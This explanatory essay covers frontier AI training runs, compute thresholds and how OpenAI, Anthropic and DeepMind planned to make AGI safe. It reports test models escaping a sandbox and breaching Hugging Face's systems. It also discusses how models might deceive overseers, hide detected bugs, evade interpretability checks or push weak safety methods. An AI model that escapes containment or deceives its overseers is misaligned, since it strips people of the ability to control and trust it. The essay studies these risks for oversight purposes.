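# AI Companies' Plans for Safe AGI and the Outside Oversight of Frontier Training Runs

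## What a frontier training run is and where outsiders could check it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds humans at most intellectual work. In 2023 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all trying to build it, and leaders at those companies said it could end in catastrophe. Each company published an account of how it would keep the technology safe. Outsiders had little way to check those accounts, because no major government required a developer to report a training run because of its size, open it to inspection or get permission for it. Researchers and campaigners proposed audits, licences and a pause. As of December 2026, some companies give outside evaluators access and some laws require disclosure, and the models are far more powerful than they were in 2023.

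A training run is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached, though some writers define it more narrowly. *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"* (Fist, Depp and Withers, 2023), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reserves the term for models with a meaningful chance of causing severe harm to public safety and national security. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by the Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024), adds that they are the largest models yet, measured by the computation used to train them. These definitions mostly cover the same few models, but they can differ because better algorithms reduce the computation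 a given ability requires, so a dangerous model may not be among the largest.

AGI is harder to define. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recounts that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the term in 2001 as the title of a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that someone else had already used it. OpenAI has published two different standards. Its Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) measures models against a well-educated adult and gives GPT-5, then a leading model, a score of 57%. Eleven months later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, qualified as AGI, saying "I think we're there", according to Constantin (2026)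 in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AI met some older definitions of AGI years ago but still doesn't meet others.

Whoever makes a promise that takes effect "when AGI arrives" also gets to decide when that is. People who want outside checks have therefore looked for triggers they can measure, mainly the amount of computation in a training run and the presence of particular dangerous abilities.

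### The stages of a model's life

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one large training run in unusual detail. Its largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, is old by now, but the sequence of work is still a guide to frontier runs.

By the time a company decides to start a frontier training run, it already knows a good deal about the model. Meta's engineers first trained many small models and extrapolated from the results to estimate the best size for their planned computing budget, which came to 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). They settled on 405 billion and 15.6 trillion. They also used the small runs, together with results from older models, to forecast the big model's score on a set of science questions, and the forecast was only slightly too low. An outsider could ask for all of this before the main run starts, along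 with a risk assessment and a plan for securing the trained model. But Fist and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no method could reliably establish in advance whether a planned model would have a given dangerous capability. A check at this stage can therefore show that a company has prepared, but very little about how the model will turn out.

Pre-training comes next and takes most of the computation in a run like Meta's. The model processes the text and repeatedly adjusts its parameters to get better at predicting the next token. Meta used up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for this. Hardware on that scale breaks often, and Meta logged 148 interruptions from faulty chips alone. Its engineers therefore regularly saved checkpoints, copies of the model's state from which they could resume. An evaluator with access to the model could also use checkpoints to test it repeatedly during training as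 its abilities grow. An outsider without that access could still learn something from the data centre, for example from reports of how its operators use the chips, although detecting a hidden run is a separate technical problem.

Post-training turns this text predictor into something people can use. In several rounds, Meta trained the model on examples of good answers and then on people's choices between pairs of answers. It also taught the model to use tools and added safety measures. An outside tester would want to see the model before those measures, to better judge what it can do, and after them, to better judge what it will do for an ordinary user. Testing both versions matters because safety training can be undone. Anyone with the parameters can cheaply train the model a little further and bring out dangerous abilities that testers had not seen.

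The company's own staff then start to use the model, often well before any customer sees it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Employees use such models to write code and do research, including research on the next model. At this stage, an outsider could ask which models are in use, what they can do, who has access and who watches them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, say a company should disclose information about capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. It is hard for outsiders to know what to ask about because, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out, they need information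 to oversee internal deployment, but only oversight could compel companies to provide it.

Release is the last stage. A company can offer the model through its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw access. Or it can publish the parameters for anyone to download, as Meta did, but it cannot take them back. Outsiders can test the model themselves after release, but if it runs on the company's servers, they can test only what the company chooses to expose.

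Real projects follow this order less neatly than the description suggests. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising Astra's training. Using those models internally was therefore part of training Astra.

### Counting the computation

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For the usual kind of language model a short formula gives a good estimate:

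training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) derives the 6 by counting the operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds four more.

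For Llama 3.1 405B the sum is

6 × (4.05 × 10^11 parameters) × (1.56 × 10^13 tokens) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which agrees with the figure Meta published for pre-training. Meta also reported that each chip managed about 400 trillion operations a second. At that speed 16,384 chips would need some 67 days without a break. So a run of this kind ties up a very large and expensive installation for more than two months, which is long enough for an inspector to visit, provided that the inspector knows it is happening.

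Many newer models use only some of their parameters for any one token (engineers call this design a "mixture of experts"), and *ÜberWeb* (2026) follows the usual practice of counting only those active parameters in the formula. Meta's figure leaves out post-training and all the trial runs. In reinforcement learning, a company has the model attempt tasks and rewards success. The formula's factor of 6 does not cover the computation needed to generate those attempts.

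Several laws nonetheless now use a compute threshold. The main reason, according to Belfield, is that a company can calculate a model's training compute beforehand, whereas governments often learn what the model can do only after the company has trained or even deployed it. A compute threshold also applies to very few firms. Belfield puts the training compute for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, ten thousand times the figure for GPT-2. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips at a single site in Texas for Astra.

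### Why a check at release comes too late

Theft is the simplest case. A thief can take a late checkpoint before launch, and it will be nearly as good as the finished model. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable disk. Meta released that model's parameters publicly, but a company that intends to keep a dangerous model under control needs security in place before the run produces anything worth stealing. Belfield reported in September 2024 that no company yet met the third of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND, at which a company could probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal insiders.

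Internal use is harder to see and could do more damage. Stix and colleagues describe two scenarios. In one, a company uses a model for its own research without realising that the model is covertly pursuing aims of its own, and so lets it help build its successors. In the other, which requires no misbehaving model, a company's private systems improve so fast that the company gathers economic and political power before anyone outside notices. Both scenarios are still hypothetical, and they acknowledge how little outsiders know about internal deployment. But their argument about incentives is plausible. A company whose best model speeds up its own research has a reason to keep that model to itself, perhaps for good, and a test that applies only at release would then never take place.

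AI models have already caused harm during development. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was still testing had escaped from a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Even the strictest examination just before release would have come too late to prevent this.

Checks at release are still useful, because the public cannot misuse a model before it has access, and the finished product is what people will use. Earlier checks would also place some burden on companies. Belfield thinks it would be slight, because only a few companies carry out such runs, once or twice a year each, and they already assess risks as part of their planning. That is reasonable for a notice or a risk assessment, but less obviously true of an approval that could delay a run on a cluster of 100,000 chips.

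### Testing, auditing, licensing and pausing

In public debate, people often confuse four things that outsiders might do: test a model, audit a company, license training or release, and pause training. Suppose people worry that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. A tester gives the model questions and tasks and reports how much it helps. An auditor checks whether the company ran the tests it promised, whether its managers heard about bad results, and whether its security works as described. The auditor needs documents and interviews that the public never sees, and a standard to judge them by. A licensing authority can use the findings of both, but unlike testers and auditors, it can stop the company from training or releasing the model by withholding permission. A pause halts some or all frontier training for a set time or until some condition is met, and it can cover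 companies whose models have passed every test.

The distinctions matter when a company cites outside scrutiny in its favour. Brockman told reporters that the US government had reviewed Astra before release and had asked for no changes. But OpenAI had not needed a licence to release the model. As Constantin noted, the review was voluntary and its framework expressly disclaims any power of preclearance.

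### The law in early 2023

At the start of 2023, no major jurisdiction required developers to report a training run, open it to inspection or seek approval for it because of its scale. China already had binding rules on algorithms, but they did not impose any of these requirements based on scale.

China's regulation of recommendation algorithms, issued at the end of 2021, created a registry of algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Developers must file information on how they trained the algorithm and on which datasets, and must complete a security self-assessment (Sheehan, 2023, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*). China's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) extended this approach to AI-generated text, images and sound from 10 January 2023. They allow officials to inspect services and, where they find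 serious security risks, to require a provider to suspend new registrations or other functions. On paper, this was more than any Western government could demand at the time. But the duties apply to services offered over the internet and the firms that supply their technology, and mainly concern what the public will read and see. The provisions contain no threshold for the size of a training run and no procedure for approving one, so a company could have trained an enormous model for its own use without triggering them. In July 2023 China added binding rules for generative AI, which also apply to services. Officials enforce these rules through registration and security assessments, according to the pseudonymous Bit Wise in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*.

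Elsewhere there was less oversight. The European Union's AI Act was still a proposal. In July 2023, Fist and colleagues described the development and deployment of frontier models in the United States as "currently largely unregulated". According to Belfield, governments found out about a new model when the company announced it, or earlier if the company chose to tell them. Outsiders had to rely on what the companies said.

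### Five questions for judging a plan

A safety plan can sound reassuring even when it is very vague. For example, a company might promise to handle the biological risks of its models responsibly. The following questions help assess how much such a promise is worth, and they apply equally well to an audit scheme or a law.

1. Does the plan name the danger? "Biological risks" could mean almost anything. A model that enables someone with ordinary laboratory training to produce a dangerous virus is a thing one can test for.

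2. Does it set out what would show that the danger is present? The company needs a test and a result that counts as failure, and it needs to fix both before anyone has seen the score. Otherwise the people who most want to release the model will decide what the score means.

3. Does it set out what the company will then do? Withholding the model from the public is one response, stopping the training run is another, and only the second prevents a still more capable version from coming into existence. If the fear is theft, the response has to start before the run ends.

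4. Can an outsider check? Somebody with no stake in the launch has to be able to see the test, the result and what the company did about it. A summary that the company wrote itself does not meet this standard, even if every word of it is true.

5. What follows if the company does not comply? The answer may be a fine, a court order, the loss of a licence or just bad publicity. Where the company can rewrite the promise in the week before it would start to bind, the answer is close to nothing, and good answers to the other questions do not make up for that.

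## How the companies planned to make AGI safe, as published by 2023

By the end of 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and researchers at DeepMind had published how they hoped to make AGI safe. Most of what they wrote concerned alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend, even when nobody is watching it or can follow what it is doing. All three expected that people would need help from other AI systems to supervise very capable AI.

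### OpenAI: build an AI that does alignment research

The most direct of these accounts is OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. They started from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method OpenAI already used on its products. RLHF trains a model on people's choices between its answers. People preferred InstructGPT, a model trained this way, to a model a hundred times larger that had only learned to predict text. The extra training took about 20,000 hours of people's time and less than 2% of the computation used to pre-train GPT-3.

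OpenAI did not expect RLHF to be enough for AGI. RLHF works only if the people giving feedback can tell good work from bad, and a future model might produce a huge codebase or a scientific paper whose flaws they cannot find. The model might then learn to tell them what they want to hear. So the second part of the plan was to train AI systems to help people judge such work. OpenAI had tried this with a model that wrote critical comments on summaries. People who saw the comments found 50% more flaws on average, and the comments still helped when other people had written the summaries to be plausible but wrong.

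The third and most ambitious part of OpenAI's plan was to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people can. OpenAI knew of no solution to alignment that would keep working however capable AI became, and thought that finding one would probably be very difficult, so it proposed to use the system to search for one. Human researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing the system's work, until they could hand over "almost all of the cognitive labor required for alignment research".

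In February 2023 OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Sam Altman, its chief executive, had drafted for a wider audience. Its main idea was to release a series of gradually stronger models, so that the company and everyone else could learn from each one while the stakes were still fairly low. On outside oversight, it said that projects like OpenAI's should "submit to independent audits before releasing new systems". Later, developers might also need to "get independent review before starting to train future systems", and leading projects might have to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to create new models. It also said that major governments should "have insight about training runs above a certain scale".

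This was more scrutiny than OpenAI then faced, but the company did not give the scale, choose an auditor or set a date for review before training. It said what it thought was important and committed only to saying more about audits later that year.

OpenAI published the third document, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), in July. It wrote that "we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI", meaning one much smarter than people, and that such a system could arrive within the decade. A new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years. Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027 in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team's first goal was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, which OpenAI could then run in large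 numbers. In a footnote, OpenAI defined success as convincing other researchers in machine learning and safety, with evidence and arguments, that the team had solved the problem.

OpenAI also pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to this work over the four years. Leike told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that this meant 20% of everything the company could already use or had ordered. The computing power was for the problem as a whole, so other teams could use some of it. Leike offered the pledge as evidence that the company was serious, since OpenAI had made it voluntarily, but this also meant that nobody could force the company to keep it.

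### Anthropic: plan for three levels of difficulty

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) describes three cases for how hard the problem could turn out to be, and what the company would do in each. Anthropic did not know which case would hold, so it did not rely on a single method.

In the optimistic case, existing methods are nearly good enough, including RLHF and Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which an AI system supplies much of the feedback by following written principles. The main dangers would then be deliberate misuse and social upheaval, and Anthropic might turn to helping policymakers with both. In the intermediate case, catastrophe is a real possibility but a large scientific effort can prevent it, and Anthropic would try to find safe ways to train powerful systems and get others to adopt them. In the pessimistic case, nobody can reliably control a system more capable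 than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic would then collect the evidence and "sound the alarm". In a slightly less bleak version, it would push for a halt while research continued.

It is hard to know which of these cases is the real one, because a model that behaves well in every test may be aligned or may only be pretending to be. Anthropic acknowledged that the worst cases "might look like optimistic scenarios up until very powerful AI systems are created". Its main hope for telling them apart was mechanistic interpretability, which means working out from a model's internal numbers what computation it is carrying out, and which the company called a "big, risky bet". Anthropic also planned to deliberately train small models to be deceptive, to learn how deception develops, and to reward models for following steps that people understand instead of only for getting results.

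Anthropic went further than OpenAI in describing a future in which it would argue for stopping, but it did not say what finding would lead it to do so. It asked readers to assume that the pessimistic case might be true until there was "sufficient evidence" against it, but left itself to decide how much evidence was sufficient. It did say that it would soon publish commitments to develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. These commitments became the threshold policies described in the next section.

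The document also defends building frontier models. Anthropic argued that many serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models, so a safety-minded company has to keep building models near the frontier. It acknowledged that this could speed up the AI race. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research, offering it to customers only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. That delay is some evidence of restraint, but the argument also supports building frontier models, which any AI company would want to do anyway.

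### DeepMind: researchers' plans without the company's endorsement

DeepMind's alignment researchers summed up one team's approach as "make AI critique itself" in a 2022 recruitment notice, *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*. They wanted to help people supervise a model, make the model's explanations match its real reasoning, and search hard for rare failures. They thought all three were necessary. Help with supervision achieves little if the model makes up a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. Even an accurate record of its reasoning might be far too long for a person to read without help. And both measures could miss very rare failures unless people deliberately searched for them.

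Debate is one way to provide this help. Two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a human judge, and one wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The judge follows only one of an enormous number of possible lines of argument, so the method works only if training makes that line a fair guide to the rest.

A fuller plan followed in March 2023 in *DeepMind alignment team's strategy*, a set of slides with a disclaimer that DeepMind had not officially endorsed it. The team expected AGI to come from scaling up existing kinds of model and training them with RLHF. It was particularly worried that a model might earn a high reward in a way its designers never wanted, or learn a goal that matched the right one during training but differed from it later. Either fault could produce a system that seeks power and hides that it is doing so.

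The team pictured training as a path through a space of possible models, and expected the path to end at a dangerous model by default. Researchers would look for a point on the path where something went wrong, perhaps where training had rewarded deception, and steer from there towards a safe model. Compared with OpenAI, the team had less faith that training methods would work by default, and more faith in tools for detecting trouble, such as interpretability and tests of dangerous capabilities. It also planned to rely less on AI systems that do alignment research, and expected other people to build most of those systems.

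The team acknowledged in the slides that its plan did not include techniques that would withstand a misaligned superintelligence. It did not expect to need them, and hoped that its own techniques would make a difference before a model became dangerous. Team members pointed out that researchers can restart training, choose the data and look inside the model. One reader replied that the model "only has to 'win' once".

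Another reader asked for similar plans from Google Brain, Meta and others. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, issued in 2022, set rules for its product teams on matters such as fairness and privacy, but it was not a plan for aligning AGI. When Elon Musk launched xAI in July 2023, he argued that an AI built to be as curious as possible about the universe would be good for humanity because it would find people interesting. He offered no test that could show this hope to be wrong.

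### How AI would help to align stronger AI

An example from Leike's interview with 80,000 Hours illustrates the idea these plans share. Suppose a model writes a program too long for any engineer to check.

The developers first train a helper model to look for bugs. Finding every bug in a long program is very hard, but checking a line the helper has flagged is much easier. People can therefore train the helper with ordinary RLHF and then use it to judge the whole program. For this to work, the helper has to report the bugs it detects. Leike described a way to test this by training two versions of one model, one to classify programs as buggy or sound and the other to describe the bugs. If the first version flags a program and the second describes no bug, the model has detected a problem that is not being reported to the people overseeing it.

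The developers next use these assisted judgements to train the stronger model. The feedback fits the rules "do not write bugs" and "do not write bugs that people will find" equally well, and a model that learned the second rule would look perfect until a bug that people had missed caused harm. Leike's team wanted to find out how models generalise from questions that people can judge to questions that people cannot. One experiment was to have a small model label examples, train a larger model on those imperfect labels, and measure how much of its ability the larger model still showed.

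Someone then has to check the result using methods different from those used in training. Leike compared this to keeping exam questions out of the lessons. If researchers train a model until their interpretability tool stops detecting deception, they may have taught it to deceive in ways the tool cannot detect. He also wanted to train some models to deceive on purpose, to see whether the checks would catch them.

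If the model passes, the developers use it to help align its successor, and each later model does the same for the next. Leike said that he had no idea how to align a system vastly smarter than people, and that perhaps nobody alive could do it. He thought that aligning the next generation, GPT-N+1, was a much easier problem, and that if human researchers could solve it, so could an AI system as good as they were. But people have to be able to trust each model's alignment research. Leike noted that fake results have survived peer review for decades, and a power-seeking system could deliberately recommend weak safety methods.

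A mistake at one stage can carry over to the next, so a method that usually works may not be good enough when it has to work many times in a row. Suppose, for illustration, that each handover has an independent 95% chance of producing a trustworthy successor. The chance that ten in a row succeed is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The odds might rise as the helpers improve, or fall as the problems get harder.

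### Is the plan circular?

The obvious objection is that people would need an aligned AI to make an aligned AI. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* calls this a chicken-and-egg problem and gives bootstrapping as one way out, in which people align the first AI helper themselves with existing methods. Leike's answer was essentially the same. In a December 2022 essay, which Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism* reproduces, he called this "a more modest goal" than solving alignment once and for all. He also argued that judging research is easier than producing it, so people could supervise work they could not have done themselves. But he put the burden of proof on anyone claiming that a new system is sufficiently aligned.

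This answers the charge logically, since the first helper need not come from another AI. Whether the plan works then depends on timing. A system might become useful for alignment research well before it can fool its supervisors, in which case they have a safe helper to start with, or it might gain both abilities at the same time. This question was one source of disagreement among the eight members of DeepMind's alignment team who compared their views in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. OpenAI had acknowledged in its 2022 plan that the least capable models able to help might already be too dangerous to use without proper alignment.

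Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the timing would be bad. Altman had sent him a draft of *Planning for AGI and beyond*, and Soares commented on a sentence that referred back to the alignment plan, writing that the approach basically fails unless the early systems are already very well aligned. Altman cut the sentence. Leike agreed with much of the premise. He too thought that people must be able to trust the first automated researcher, but he was more hopeful that they could achieve this with a system of about human ability.

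The plan also depends on how much more capable each generation of AI is than the last. *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan*, a long critique from December 2022, argues that a system with an IQ of 100 might devise safety methods that work on one with an IQ of 102 but fail on one with an IQ of 200. If capability can jump that far in one generation, the problem Leike called "substantially easier" is no longer easy. The claim that judging work is easier than producing it is also more convincing for computer bugs than for alignment research, where a flaw might show up only in a system too powerful to correct. For reasons like these, *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* welcomed the commitment of people and computing power in July 2023 but remained "deeply, deeply skeptical" that the plan made the hard parts any easier.

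### Would the company slow down when it needed to?

Even if the technical idea is sound, a company has to choose to use its automated researchers for alignment and wait for the results. The December 2022 critique listed six things that had to go right for OpenAI's plan to prevent catastrophe and found that OpenAI had dealt adequately with only the first, building the assistant. OpenAI had not explained how it would hold back other research while the assistant worked on alignment, or how it would decide that a more powerful assistant was safe to build. The critique estimated that OpenAI then had about 100 researchers working mainly on making AI more capable and 30 on alignment, a ratio that would stay the same if an assistant doubled everyone's output.

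Leike saw this problem early. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes his March 2022 post, in which he granted that a system built for alignment research might be very close in design to one that speeds up AI progress even more. By the time it was useful for safety, AI systems might already be automating AI research in general. He later told 80,000 Hours that AI systems able to do such research were coming whether or not OpenAI built them, and that his team's job was to make them trustworthy enough to use. That is a reasonable account of what one team can do, but it doesn't address the worry, which was about everyone else at the company.

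MIRI's leaders disagreed with OpenAI's plan but praised the company for publishing it. In December 2022, *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, written by Rob Bensinger on their behalf, called on Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans too. Publishing a plan forces a company to put its main assumptions in one place, where others can find the mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, suspected that the two companies had no plan at all, while Soares guessed that individual researchers had several incompatible ones. Leike replied that he would like to see more critiques, and readers wrote some. One asked OpenAI to turn its assumptions into testable predictions and set up a way to change course if they failed. Another described the plan as a list of simplified problems that OpenAI had mistaken for solutions. Anthropic's document and the DeepMind slides both appeared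 within about three months of the challenge, though it may not have prompted them.

Soares's other comments on Altman's draft were about pace. He was glad that OpenAI would treat the risks as existential and grow more cautious over time. But he did not believe that releasing weak systems would prepare anyone for a problem that first appears in a system powerful enough to kill everyone, and he suspected that the argument was an excuse to continue exciting work. He thought that if companies stopped making AI more capable that day, alignment researchers would still need years to catch up. In the final version, Altman added that safety progress needed to speed up relative to capability progress. Soares concluded that Altman had left more room for views like his without engaging with the arguments for them.

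The best-known criticism of the February post came from the blogger Scott Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023). He asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want as soon as climate change becomes a real threat, while continuing to pump oil. He thought OpenAI was similarly promising great care near the dangerous point while planning no change for the present and keeping for itself the decision about when that point had come. He argued that if OpenAI wanted a gradual transition, it would release a model, wait for society and researchers to catch up, and only then release another. Instead, it had released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February, and was about to announce GPT-4.

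Alexander thought OpenAI had better arguments than an oil company would. Safety researchers may learn more from advanced models than from weak ones, so a careful company might build a lead now and use it for safety later. Faster progress now could also use up the easy improvements in algorithms, so that later growth would depend on huge, conspicuous computers. And an early accident might frighten governments into acting while there was still time. He doubted all three arguments. No company had kept a lead for long, and the researchers he knew already had more than enough to study in existing models. Each argument also relied on the same companies behaving much better later, when they would have more money at stake.

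Still, he partly welcomed the post. OpenAI had volunteered statements that the public could hold it to, and other companies might follow. He singled out a clause in OpenAI's Charter that commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI and help it instead. The clause describes a typical trigger as a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years. He wanted OpenAI to say who would decide whether the trigger had been met and what the company would then do. This was good advice, because a promise with a fixed trigger is much harder to reinterpret when keeping it would hurt the company.

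### What became of the plans

The 20% pledge was the most measurable promise in any of these documents, and it failed within a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, which had about 25 members left. Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work for a Fortune investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. They said that the team never came close to getting 20%, that it drew on the ordinary quarterly budget, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more. Leike wrote publicly that the team had at times been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

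OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Altman and Brockman did answer Leike's public criticism. They thanked him and wrote that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model, with close testing and world-class security. Their reply put much more weight on testing models under development than on preparing methods for far more powerful ones, which had been the Superalignment team's purpose. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their shares in the company if they criticised it openly. They agreed that the team had faced a shortage, which fits what Leike said publicly, but disagreed about when it had become serious. Five said that it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and Altman then returned, while another said that the team had been short from the start.

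The wording of the pledge had made it easy for OpenAI to fall short. One source told Kahn that nobody had ever settled how to count the 20%. It could have meant 5% in each of the four years, or very little for three years and most of it in the last. The pledge was also a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would matter less as the company grew. If OpenAI went on to use ten times that amount over the four years, keeping the pledge in full would have taken 2% of the total. Outsiders couldn't see how OpenAI allocated its compute, so the public learned of the shortfall only because employees talked to a journalist.

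The team published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. OpenAI kept pursuing the larger idea after the team ended, but with a different emphasis. In October 2025 Altman said that the company aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, whereas the 2023 goal had been an automated alignment researcher. The critics had worried that a company able to build an automated alignment researcher would use it for all kinds of AI research. By 2026 OpenAI was using other models to help supervise the training of GPT-6 Astra, so part of the 2022 plan had become ordinary practice. This practice has not made OpenAI's models reliably safe to develop, as their escape from a test environment that year showed.

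Google DeepMind's plan has moved from researchers' slides to something closer to a company position. By August 2024 the company had a main team for technical work on existential risk, according to *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, 2024). In April 2025 it published a much longer technical approach to AGI safety, which focuses on misuse and misalignment. To address misalignment, the company proposes to train the model well, with AI systems helping people oversee it, and to monitor the model and restrict what it can reach in case the training fails. This fixes a weakness in the 2023 slides, which relied on catching the problem before a model became dangerous and offered little if that failed. But the approach is still a research programme, and it does not oblige the company to stop if the research goes badly.

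Leike moved to Anthropic, where he continued to work on alignment. Researchers there have been encouraged by existing models but do not think they have solved the main problem. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for Anthropic's staff, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Leike said that the field was still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman, and his colleague Evan Hubinger agreed that the crucial test would be overseeing systems smarter than people. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* is less positive about current models, noting that companies still struggle to build ones that reliably do what people tell them. Anthropic's optimistic and intermediate cases would predict the good behaviour seen so far, but the company said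 in 2023 that people might also see it in the pessimistic case, until models became powerful enough for the difference to matter.

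## Company rules that tie further training to danger thresholds

In September 2023, six months after saying it might one day call for a halt to AI development, Anthropic published a much more definite rule for its own training runs. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In these threshold policies, a company names a dangerous capability in advance and promises to put certain safeguards in place or stop if one of its models turns out to have it.

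Much of the idea came from ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models and is now called METR. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, reports in *Scaling AI Safely* that ARC Evals helped Anthropic write its policy and published an outline of the approach a few days after the policy came out. OpenAI used different terms for much the same structure.

A company worried that its model could help someone make a biological weapon can set rules for training before it sees any test results. It first works out who might make such a weapon and what they lack. A student with one biology course might gain far more from a chatbot than a government with its own weapons laboratory, which would gain little. The company therefore sets the danger level at a model that would let someone like the student produce a known pathogen. It then designs tests that show whether a model is near that level,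 and decides how often to run them during training. If a model scores too high, the company must have safeguards ready, such as security against theft of the model and filters that block dangerous requests, or stop training until it does.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-1 is for systems that obviously cannot cause a catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. An ASL-2 model might give someone information about biological weapons that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be very useful.

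A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially increases the risk that someone deliberately causes a catastrophe, compared with using search engines and textbooks. It also reaches ASL-3 if it shows early signs of being able to survive and copy itself without human help, which Anthropic defined as succeeding at half of a list of tasks. Anthropic set no numerical threshold for misuse because it was still developing the tests with outside experts. It used "catastrophe" to mean large-scale harm directly caused by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

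Anthropic did not assign a model a lower level because of its safety training. It counted anything the model could do after extra work costing less than 1% of the original training cost, because someone who stole the model could probably remove its refusals for less than that.

The safeguards for ASL-3 covered theft and internal use, which a check at release would miss. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to have security good enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal it, and even a government could steal it only at significant expense. Before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's staff, leading experts had to spend dozens of hours on each dangerous topic trying and failing to get seriously harmful help from it. Anthropic would also log its staff's use of the model and watch the logs for harmful use or attempts by the model to act in the outside world.

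Anthropic did not define ASL-4 but promised to do so before it trained an ASL-3 model. It compared this to "building the airplane while flying it".

Anthropic promised to pause training and investigate if a test gave a warning before the next level's security was ready. If the warning turned out to be false, the company would write better tests and update the policy before continuing. If the danger was close, training would stay paused until that security was in place. If the model had already passed the danger level, Anthropic would lock down access to its parameters, and senior staff, including the chief executive, would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

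A staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, was in charge of carrying out the policy and reported every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic had created to keep its public mission in view. Changes to the policy needed the board's approval after consultation with the Trust, and Anthropic had to write them into the document before acting on them. But Anthropic did not specify who would decide that a warning was false, and nobody outside the company and its Trust had a formal say. An emergency clause also allowed a "substantial loosening" if, for example, a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic said it would use this clause only in consultation with governments.

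### Testing a run as it grows

Anthropic promised to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months. Effective compute accounts for better methods, so if a new technique achieves the same ability with half as many operations, each operation counts double.

Take a run that grows from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, with a test at the start and no change in methods. The compute rule gives these points:

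4 × 10^25 FLOP: test

16 × 10^25 = 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP: next test, but the run has already ended

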